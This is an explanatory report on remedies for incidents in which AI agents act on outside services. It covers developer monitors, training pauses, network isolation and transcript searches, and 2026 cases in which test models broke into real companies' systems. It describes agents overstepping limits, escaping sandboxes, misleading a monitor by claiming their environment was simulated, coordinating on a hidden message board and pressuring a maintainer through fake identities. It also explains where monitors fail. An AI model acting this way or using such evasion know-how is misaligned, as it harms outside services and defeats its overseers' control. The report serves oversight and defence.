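# Remedies for AI agent incidents: what developers can do and what the services their agents visit can do

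## Who controls an agent's request, and when

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can load web pages, submit forms and change records as well as write text. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents more broadly, as any AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions with an open-ended environment, such as phoning someone or shopping online. Many of these actions take place on computers that belong to someone else. An incident is an event in which an agent acts on such an outside service in a way that its user did not intend or the service did not permit. A remedy is any technical, organisational or legal measure that prevents, stops or repairs the harm, or gives the injured party redress.

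The subject became pressing in 2026. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government agency websites.

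The developer is the company that trains the model, and it often also runs the agent. The deployer is the person or business that sets the agent to work. The service operator runs the website, interface or system that receives the agent's requests. (Some AI companies use "operator" for their business customers, who are called deployers here.) An agent can also harm people who have no control over its requests. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

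### The path of one form submission

Suppose a small events firm asks an agent to find out what a city's permit office charges to close a street for a day. The office's website shows the fee only after an applicant submits the form, so the agent fills it in and submits it. The office now has an application from the firm, which had only asked the agent for the fee.

An agent's request begins with a task. The deployer knows what it wants done and chooses which tools the agent may have. If the developer hosts the model, it receives the task as part of the prompt. The permit office doesn't know about the task yet. Either the deployer or the developer could prevent the later steps by withholding a tool, because the model can't submit a form without a tool for doing so.

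Next the model writes a tool call, a structured request for the software around it to perform an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The call consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments, here the page's address and the values for the form's fields. It is only text until another program executes it, and whoever runs that program can read the call and decline to carry it out. A real-time monitor, a program that checks an agent's actions as they happen, can also block the call at this point.

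Shi and DiFranzo use "harness" for the software layer of tool adapters, permissions, memory and records that turns a model's output into an outside action. The harness translates the tool call into a web request. Under HTTP, the web's protocol, it typically sends a form like this one as a POST request. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) specifies that a request has a method and a target, and may also carry header fields with information about the client and content, which here is whatever the model entered in the form. Once the harness has sent the request, the developer's side can no longer control it. The harness can close the connection, but a server that already has the whole form may still process it.

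On many sites, the request first reaches a gateway, an intermediary that receives the site's traffic and forwards it to the service operator's own server. Cloudflare sells this service to website owners, and its *Default HTTP Privacy* describes the order of events. Cloudflare's network decrypts the request and checks it against the customer's rules, which can include firewall rules and rate limits. It then answers from a stored copy of the page if it can, and otherwise forwards the request to the customer's own server, the "origin server". A stored copy cannot answer a form submission, so the permit application goes through to the origin server. The service operator can first see and reject the request at the gateway.

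The application, the program that handles permits, runs on the origin server. Its owners know who may apply, whether trial submissions are acceptable and what a submission triggers. The application can still reject the form, ask for confirmation or put the form in a queue. If it accepts the form, it writes a record to a database and perhaps emails a clerk. After that, the request can no longer be stopped, but the office can cancel the record. A client could in principle use HTTP's DELETE method to remove something it had created, but Fielding notes that relatively few resources allow it, so the developer or deployer would usually have to ask the office to cancel the record.

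### Who can see what

The developer's main advantage is the transcript, a record of the run that includes the prompt, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Anyone who read the transcript in the permit case would notice that the agent was asked about a fee but completed an application. They might still not know whether the office would object, because one office may accept tentative applications while another treats each as a signed declaration, and the page the agent loaded may not state the office's policy.

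The service operator, by contrast, knows its own rules but not the firm's actual question. It sees only a network address, some headers, the contents of the form and the pattern of any earlier requests, and it cannot work out the question from these. Signs of automation would not help it much either, since HTTP has never required a person at the other end. Fielding's list of ordinary client programs includes household appliances and light bulbs.

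*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect AI agents, explains that they are harder to pick out than older bots because they use real browsers and do what people typically do there. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that most do not disclose to outsiders by default that they are AI. At least six of the 30 use code and network addresses designed to mimic human browsing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A request signature, a cryptographic mark that lets a service check which key holder sent a request, would provide part of the identifying information that services lack.

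*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this split an "observability gap". The affected service has the traffic but cannot tell from it which company's model was involved, let alone which customer's account. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts, but a complaint from outside gives it no efficient way to find the right run among all those in progress then. Investigators can already close the gap for a single incident by combining platform records, infrastructure logs and legal process. Chocron and colleagues worry about volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations and agents can produce incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

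Control is split between the developer and the service in much the same way as knowledge. The permit office can refuse the form, but it cannot end the task, so the agent may try another page or another city's website. The developer can end the task but cannot withdraw a form that has already arrived. Some measures work even when only one party adopts them. Chan and colleagues include here the "oversight layer", which lets someone intervene in an agent's actions, and the rollback, which undoes an action already carried out. An identity label for agents, however, is useless until the other party recognises it.

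### Before, during and after

For remedies, an agent's request has three stages. Before the agent sends the request, only the deployer and the developer can control it. While it is live, only the service operator can. After it has taken effect, it is too late for prevention, and only repair, notice and redress remain. Each side generally needs the other's information to provide these.

A live request is one that a service has received but not yet answered or put into effect. A service usually does both at the same time, but it can answer first. For example, a server can use HTTP status code 202 to acknowledge a request it has not yet acted on. A permit office that replied "received, pending review" would have answered the agent but could still discard the form, and the effect matters for a remedy more than the answer does. Without such a delay, the live period is short, often well under a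 second for a plain web form. A person at the permit office could not step in that quickly, so any check has to be automatic or hold the request open.

On the agent's side, Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that a checkpoint that appears after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". They also audited 63 public papers and documents on agents to see how much outsiders can learn about such checkpoints. Of these, 40 clearly showed the link between agent and tools, and 37 clearly showed monitoring records. Only 6 made clear where a checkpoint stood, 2 how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a company may have controls that it has never described in public. Still, a service operator would mostly be unable to tell from published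 material whether anyone could have halted an agent.

All of this concerns a single request, which is much smaller than a task. HTTP is "stateless", meaning that a server can interpret each request on its own. Under the standard, a server must not assume that two requests on the same connection come from the same client, unless the connection is secured and specific to that client. Service operators therefore build sessions, using a login or a cookie (a small token that the browser sends back each time) to tie a series of requests to one visitor. The permit office sees only its own session, which may be only part of the task. Finding out the fee might take one session there or a session at each of five city websites, and Chocron and colleagues point out that one task can spawn several agents.

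A developer can stop a task between an agent's requests, even though it cannot recall a request already sent. An agent works in rounds: the model asks for an action, the harness performs it and reports the result, and the model continues. Whoever runs this loop can decline to start the next round. Suppose an agent is filing permit forms with a list of cities, and each form has two pages, with a "confirm" button on the second. If the developer notices a mistake after the first page has gone out, it can end the task before the confirmation, leaving the permit office with an unfinished draft. If the form has only one page, ending the task would be too late for that office but would spare the next city on the list.

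A developer can stop a task without switching off the model. Chan and colleagues distinguish the model from an agent instance, which is one running copy for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. Developers can halt one instance while other users' agents keep running. Service operators often have less precise control, because blocking a network address also shuts out anyone else who shares it.

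### Where the agent runs

The remedies depend heavily on whose computers the model and the harness run on, which the permit example did not specify. In a developer's own test or training run, the developer is also the deployer, or shares that role with a testing partner. The developer has the whole transcript and can stop the run without interrupting a customer's work. The standard precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems.

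In principle, a developer has the most control over an agent during testing, but developers also deliberately remove some safeguards there. In the cybersecurity tests it reported on in July 2026, Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released products, because these safeguards interfere with measuring what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as the single layer of defence in such tests, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. When a partner builds the test environment, the partner controls the network connection while the developer controls the model.

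When a product runs on the developer's servers, the customer is the deployer, but the developer still operates the system that carries out the agent's requests. Anthropic's web search and code execution tools work this way. The model's calls run on Anthropic's servers and usually finish before the customer's software sees them. The customer therefore has little chance to catch a single bad request, while the developer could in principle check every one. Anthropic's released models do ship with real-time classifiers, but the ones it describes look for prohibited cyber activity, such as malware development, and would probably not flag an unwanted permit application.

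Other agents run on the user's side, some of them inside the user's own browser, as the bot-detection seller Castle notes in its post *From detection to trust*. Often the developer still hosts the model while the harness runs on the customer's machines. Anthropic states that the customer's own code executes the vast majority of tool use on its platform. In this setup, the developer sees each tool call the model writes and whatever result the harness chooses to return. The developer can refuse to continue the run, but it cannot see the web request the harness sent or check that the request matched the call.

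If the deployer downloads an open model and runs it on its own hardware, the developer has no transcript to read and no run to halt. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing method, which depends on a host's logs. A deployer who rents an open model from a hosting company can still be traced, because the host keeps the logs. It is hard to say how often service operators meet fully self-hosted agents. Nearly all the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so most mainstream agents probably run on a large developer's model, but an index of popular products would not include one person with a downloaded model and a script. If that person's agent sends the permit form, the office has no developer to call, and its own gateway and application are the only controls that the deployer does not run.

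## How developers block an action or suspend their agents

A real-time monitor can block a form after the model writes the tool call but before the harness sends anything to the permit office. Developers can also act on many agents at once by pausing evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do), halting a training run or cutting off internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI did all of these things between July and October 2026.

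### Stopping a single tool call

Anthropic described such a monitor on 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It is a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, is trying to escape from it, or has unexpectedly obtained internet access.

Suppose an agent in a test tries to connect to an address outside its sandbox. The harness holds the call while the classifier checks it. If the classifier finds nothing wrong, the run continues. If it flags the call, the harness blocks it, and the system ends the task and alerts a person. The request never reaches the outside service, even if that person is slow to respond. Unexpected internet access is harder to handle because a model usually discovers an open connection by using it, so at least one request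 may have gone out before there is anything to flag.

In Claude Code, its product for programmers, Anthropic uses a milder response than ending the task. According to the company's September 2026 assessment of the incidents, a feature called auto mode also checks proposed actions before they run, except those that an explicit rule already allows. It denies an action that matches a block rule and gives the agent the reason. The agent keeps running and can choose a different action. After three denials in a row, the user sees a dialog asking whether to approve.

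A developer might prefer to deny a flagged action rather than end the task because monitors raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless call in a thousand, and a typical task takes 200 calls. If every flag ends the task, about 18% of harmless tasks stop early (1 − 0.999^200). If a flag only denies the action, the agent loses an average of one action in every five tasks and works around it. A monitor that ends tasks therefore has to be very accurate or look for something rare. Anthropic's classifier looks for escapes from a test environment, which should be rare in most tests.

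Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. If a blocked attempt earns nothing while an undetected one earns a reward, training will favour attempts that the classifier misses. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid this incentive.

When an agent runs on a customer's machines, the developer can intervene only through the model. OpenAI monitors many of its customers' agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. When the monitor blocks a request before the answer starts to arrive, the customer's software receives HTTP status code 403, the web's standard refusal. Because the blocked request was for the model's next step, the refusal ends the loop, but it does not undo earlier actions, such as a web form that the harness has already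 sent. According to OpenAI's help pages, nobody can resume a conversation in the programming interface after such a stop. OpenAI can stop a run this way only if it can tell that successive requests continue the same conversation. Otherwise it can alert the customer but does not stop the run automatically. The monitoring does not cover one of OpenAI's interfaces, although other safety checks still apply there.

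A developer can also check which site an agent is about to open. *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing* (Taylor, 2026) explains to website owners how a check called Aura can stop ChatGPT's agents from opening a site. An agent that cannot open the permit office's site cannot find or submit the form there. The block also burdens the site's owner, who loses these visitors and has to gather logs and test results to support a request for review. If the office wanted agents to read its fee information but not to file applications, a block on the whole site would prevent both.

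Loading a page can do harm even when the agent submits nothing. In OpenAI's example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, to make an agent load an address that contains the user's private data. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites helps, but many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination.

### Why a half-hour alert is too late for a web form

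OpenAI's main monitoring system for its own training and tests depended on people to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) introduced the system on 18 August, after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces in the system.

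When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's August posts leave the decision to staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases as an end goal.

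Suppose an agent under this system submits the permit form at noon, and the office's database records the application one second later. Even if the activity surfaced immediately, an alert at 12:30 and a pause at 1:00 would both meet OpenAI's targets. An agent filing one form a minute would have filed about 60 by then. Even an alert within ten seconds would come too late to stop the first form.

*OpenAI pauses work on top AI models* (Arntz, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent got around an internet restriction during a training task. The monitor raised an urgent alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later, both well inside the targets. The run should then have stopped automatically, so OpenAI evidently had some automatic stop in place by that date, but it failed. The agent continued for roughly another two and a half hours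 until someone stopped it by hand, so quick detection achieved little without a dependable way to stop the run. OpenAI has not reported any compromise of an outside system in this case.

Half an hour matters much less when an agent works for days. OpenAI tested its monitors on records of the Hugging Face incident and concluded that the system it had deployed by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Staff could have used both 30-minute windows in full and still stopped the runs in time. The test may somewhat overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. But long runs are common in such incidents. The runs in Anthropic's cases each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

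OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing power it uses to run the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that, by late October, came before the human response. Layering reduces the computing power needed, because the detector that uses the least checks everything and the more demanding ones check only what it passes on.

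### Replaying the monitors on real incidents

Anthropic tried its monitors on the transcripts of three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a target machine. The September assessment gives separate results for each model.

| Model in the incident | Cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
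|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

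Anthropic ships cyber classifiers with its released models to prevent their use for hacking, and these classifiers would have blocked all three incidents. Anthropic tested three versions, and each one triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, which were still part of the instructions. Those instructions described an offensive hacking exercise, so they would probably have triggered the classifiers even if the model had then behaved perfectly. Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

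Anthropic believes that auto mode would have prevented the harm in two of the three runs. To find out what a model does after a denial, Anthropic restarted the runs from the blocked action a limited number of times. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, and Anthropic believes that auto mode would have kept blocking it because the variations were simple. The research model rarely continued after a block, but auto mode blocked so few of its actions that it might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic suggests that this was because the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode is instructed not to block intended exercise activity.

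The low rate also weakens auto mode's fallback, a dialog that appears after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, three consecutive actions would all be denied about 29% of the time at Mythos 5's rate, 17% at Opus 4.7's, and about once in 2,900 tries at the research model's. Real denials tend to cluster, so these figures are rough, but a user would have been far less likely to see the dialog with the research model.

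The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, so it could not have blocked anything. Its near-total failure on Mythos 5 still matters for blocking, because other monitors also read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor classified the activity as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

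However, a monitor that could not see the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the research model. The actual monitor flagged nothing in the research model's messages, calls or results, and caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. Running two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, might catch both incidents but would cost more. Anthropic does not report testing this.

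OpenAI also relies heavily on models' written reasoning. Fortune (2026) notes that research, including Anthropic's, has found that such reasoning does not reliably reveal a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

Anthropic also reports that its new escape classifier "reliably" catches the behaviour in these incidents. But it gives no rate, and it built the classifier in response to these same incidents, so the result is weaker evidence about future incidents than the older tools' results.

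### Controls that were off during testing

None of these monitors was running during the incidents. The cyber classifiers would block a hacking evaluation at its instructions, before the model could start the task. The good replay results therefore apply to released products, not to the tests in which the incidents happened.

OpenAI had a similar gap. Before July it monitored many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident occurred. It also ran those evaluations without the ordinary protections of its products. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure in the same type of evaluation, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in ChatGPT's normal harness with its normal system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. However, evaluators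 may want to leave those instructions out when they are testing the most a model can do.

A narrower monitor avoids part of this conflict. Anthropic's August classifier can allow the hacking exercise and respond only when the model tries to leave the test environment, so evaluators have less reason to turn it off. Anthropic was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

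### Pausing evaluations and training

A developer that suspects a group of actions but cannot tell which ones are dangerous can stop them all, without judging each one as a monitor must. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July and stopped every cyber evaluation that day, as soon as it found runs that might have reached the internet. It did not need to know first what the models had done there.

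Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk reinforcement learning. By the end of August, cyber evaluations and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, remained paused pending a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

OpenAI's first pause covered research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited route for running code, then examined each workload separately. It also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Arntz reports that after the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

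OpenAI says its new security requirements impose a heavy burden, including delays to frontier research, but gives no total. In a security effort that began in April, before the incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. A pause can also delay safety research, which uses the same computers and models. For this reason, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first, or at least gave it priority when deciding what could restart.

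The value of a pause depends on how the developer uses the time. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to the summer's incidents. Finding them was therefore useful, although Anthropic evidently missed some.

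Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping development. The summer's pauses were also aimed at training and testing, so they would hardly have affected a service, such as a permit office, whose visitors were customers' agents.

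### Closing the network

Developers can stop an agent from sending a form by cutting off its network access, without having to judge whether the form is harmful. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a program can connect to the outside only if someone has allowed the connection. For hacking evaluations, Anthropic recommends a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself.

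This control depends on how well it is configured. Anthropic's incidents began with a connection that a testing partner had left open by mistake, and OpenAI's models got past their restrictions by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI has since designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service is not enough to reach the internet.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations when it reported that models had misused real websites, some of them belonging to government agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". That condition is sensible but hard to meet, because the monitoring must recognise misuse of an ordinary website as well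 as an escape from a sandbox. The suspension also applies only to evaluations, though the report described unintended actions during Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well.

Two weeks later, Mehrotra (2026) reported in *OpenAI is locking its most advanced AI models offline* that OpenAI's most advanced models would practise only on a simulated internet. An agent there can submit a permit application to a copy of the office's site without the application reaching a clerk.

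An agent's behaviour on a copy of a website is an imperfect guide to its behaviour on the real one, because real sites change their layouts, break and have rules that the copy may lack. A model may also work out that it is on a copy. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs respectively, but only when they had stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is difficult to interpret. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly claim that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 had done.

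### Tests on a partner's computers

When a partner runs the test, the developer relies on the partner to apply most of these controls. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows internally. The partner should keep the sandbox off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. It should also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. The model should be instructed to stop and report if it finds one.

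Another practice is to confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for a route outside it. OpenAI reported that, before the Hugging Face incident, its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

The prompt should name the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic recommends writing a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact ("You do not have internet access"). In its own incidents, the prompts had falsely stated that the model had no internet access, so a model that found a working connection had reason to conclude that the internet it reached was fake. An instruction would have applied whether the internet was real or fake.

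Partners should also run a monitor over the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and end the run if the model goes outside it. The monitor matters most when a test requires internet access, because the model can't then be kept in a sealed sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model took unauthorised actions. For such tests, Anthropic intends to work out with each evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

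Anthropic still depends on its partners to do all this. If Anthropic hosts the model, it can refuse to continue a run, but it has to learn of the problem in time.

Even that refusal is impossible with a model that anyone can download. The deployer can build a monitor into the harness but can just as easily remove it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its Hugging Face agents soon. Pauses and monitors at two companies will then cover a smaller share of the agents that can cause such incidents.

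### Rules that the monitor does not know

Even a monitor that works as designed can allow an action that the service forbids. The evaluation that led to the false police tip in July was designed to run on live websites. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid the model to submit forms. A classifier that looks for escapes would have had little to flag, because the agent had permission to visit the website. A monitor that enforced only those instructions might also have allowed the form submission.

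Sometimes a monitor cannot even recognise harm that has already occurred. Anthropic suggests that its offline monitor found nothing to flag in the research model's tool calls and results partly because the transcript alone gave little indication that anyone had been harmed. The affected company would have been better able to tell.

A monitor in the permit case would at least have access to the firm's question, so it could detect that the firm had asked what the fee was and that the agent was about to file an application. But the office's website shows the fee only after an applicant submits the form, so submitting it is also the obvious way to answer the question. The monitor could block every form, but then the agent couldn't use the search boxes on many sites. Holding the call and asking the firm for approval is probably the best the developer's side can do, though the firm may not know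 the office's policy on trial applications either.

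## How developers find and investigate incidents after the fact

When no monitor stops an agent, the developer still has the transcript. A developer who reads it weeks later cannot take back permit applications the agent filed, but can learn why the agent filed them and which offices received them, so that those offices can cancel them. Anthropic found all four of the break-ins it disclosed between July and September 2026 by reading transcripts, one of them about seven months after it happened.

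### How a transcript search works

Suppose a developer suspects that its agents have been filing permit applications nobody asked for. It first chooses which runs to search, perhaps every run in which the agent had a browser. It then scans them for a simple sign of outside access, such as the address of a government website. An address doesn't prove that the agent connected to the site, because a model can write one from memory or read one in a document. A person or another model therefore reads the flagged runs more closely. For the few that still look suspicious, investigators go through the transcript action by action to establish what the agent sent, what came back and what the model wrote about its reasons.

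Anthropic began searching its evaluation runs for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, an internal research model broke into another company's system in one, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in another.

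Anthropic could at first reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. An outside complaint would therefore not have led the company to these runs.

### The incident that the July search missed

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was going to review the incidents. It had happened in January, in one of a set of runs that also had internet access but that Anthropic's July search had missed.

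The July search had gone wrong at the first step, identifying which runs had internet access. Anthropic explains that it had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search them. The agents overlooked this set of runs. Careful reading later in the process could not have made up for that, because nobody was reading the transcripts from those runs.

Anthropic then ran a much broader search with a cruder filter. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. The transcripts included everything from its Frontier Red Team (which tests its models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records from reinforcement learning. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed.

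The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16 (0.5^4), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The result also doesn't rule out milder incidents, such as an unwanted permit application, and Anthropic did report some milder cases on real websites in October. The search would do little for the permit office if a customer's agent had filed the form, because the records Anthropic lists come from its own testing and training.

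### Why people cannot read every flagged run

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. When incidents are this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. A detector that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only about one in 236 flagged runs would be a real incident.

Reviewing the flagged runs would take one person about 35 weeks at an hour per run, and an hour is probably too little. The Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely has more than 2,000 actions. The model attacked its assigned target for roughly the first 1,800, and the intrusion occupies only about 150 actions near the end, so a reviewer who stopped halfway would have missed it.

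The wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person about 77 working years to read at one minute each, so Anthropic used Claude for the closer review. Claude would also have had to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly sent just one in 10,000 harmless transcripts to human reviewers, they would still have had about 920 to read to find seven runs. Anthropic does not report Claude's error rate at this stage or how many transcripts people read.

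Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a run would leave fewer flagged runs to review but miss more incidents. A reviewing model can also be misled into dismissing a correct suspicion. In a replay, one of Anthropic's monitors did so because of Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. A smaller company would probably have to search fewer records or wait for someone to complain.

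### What Anthropic found in the transcripts

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, the testing partner that had left an internet connection open by mistake.

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing against the intended target, the model looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. In the most aggressive of the four runs, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the business's system no longer responded. This incident probably happened in April 2026, because Anthropic gives that date for the earliest incident it disclosed in July, and Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models involved.

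OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case. One of its models, also in an Irregular exercise, exploited a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July, two days after Anthropic reported its own findings to Irregular. One developer's search can therefore help another that uses the same testing partner.

The research model lost its target because the machine it was attacking was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the internet and ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, scanned about 9,000 addresses, and took the machines it found for targets meant for other competitors. It got into one company's system with basic techniques, such as reading passwords from an exposed page, and installed a script for controlling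 the machine remotely. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped. This apparently happened in June 2026, a date the model discusses in its reasoning.

Anthropic first wrote that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, then corrected the number to one on 10 September. Even with the full transcript, it can be hard to tell an attempted break-in from a successful one.

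In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found another organisation's machine on the internet, took a password from a file there and gained administrator access. It collected more credentials, weakened the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance. Anthropic published the case on 9 September.

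### Noticing the traffic first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident within days, without searching transcripts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run within an hour of the alert.

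AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

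Ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, so false alarms were hardly a problem here. A detector with the same 1% error rate would raise about one false alarm, and experts could read every run anyway. A low base rate becomes an obstacle when a developer has to search a huge archive without knowing where to start, and an alarm tied to a particular machine gives the developer a starting point.

AISI was also somewhat lucky. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it only because the agent used Tor. Such monitoring is much less likely to detect an agent that sends a permit form over an ordinary connection.

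AISI also held the transcripts of both companies' models. Another company's agent had left an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in public view, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reused it. OpenAI could not have traced the token to its origin from its own transcripts alone, and it learned of the incident only when AISI told it on 3 August.

### OpenAI's 50 petabytes

OpenAI had early signs of trouble and did not follow them up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission.

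In another case, outsiders found the incident first. According to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), a group called Nightingale Collective discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September.

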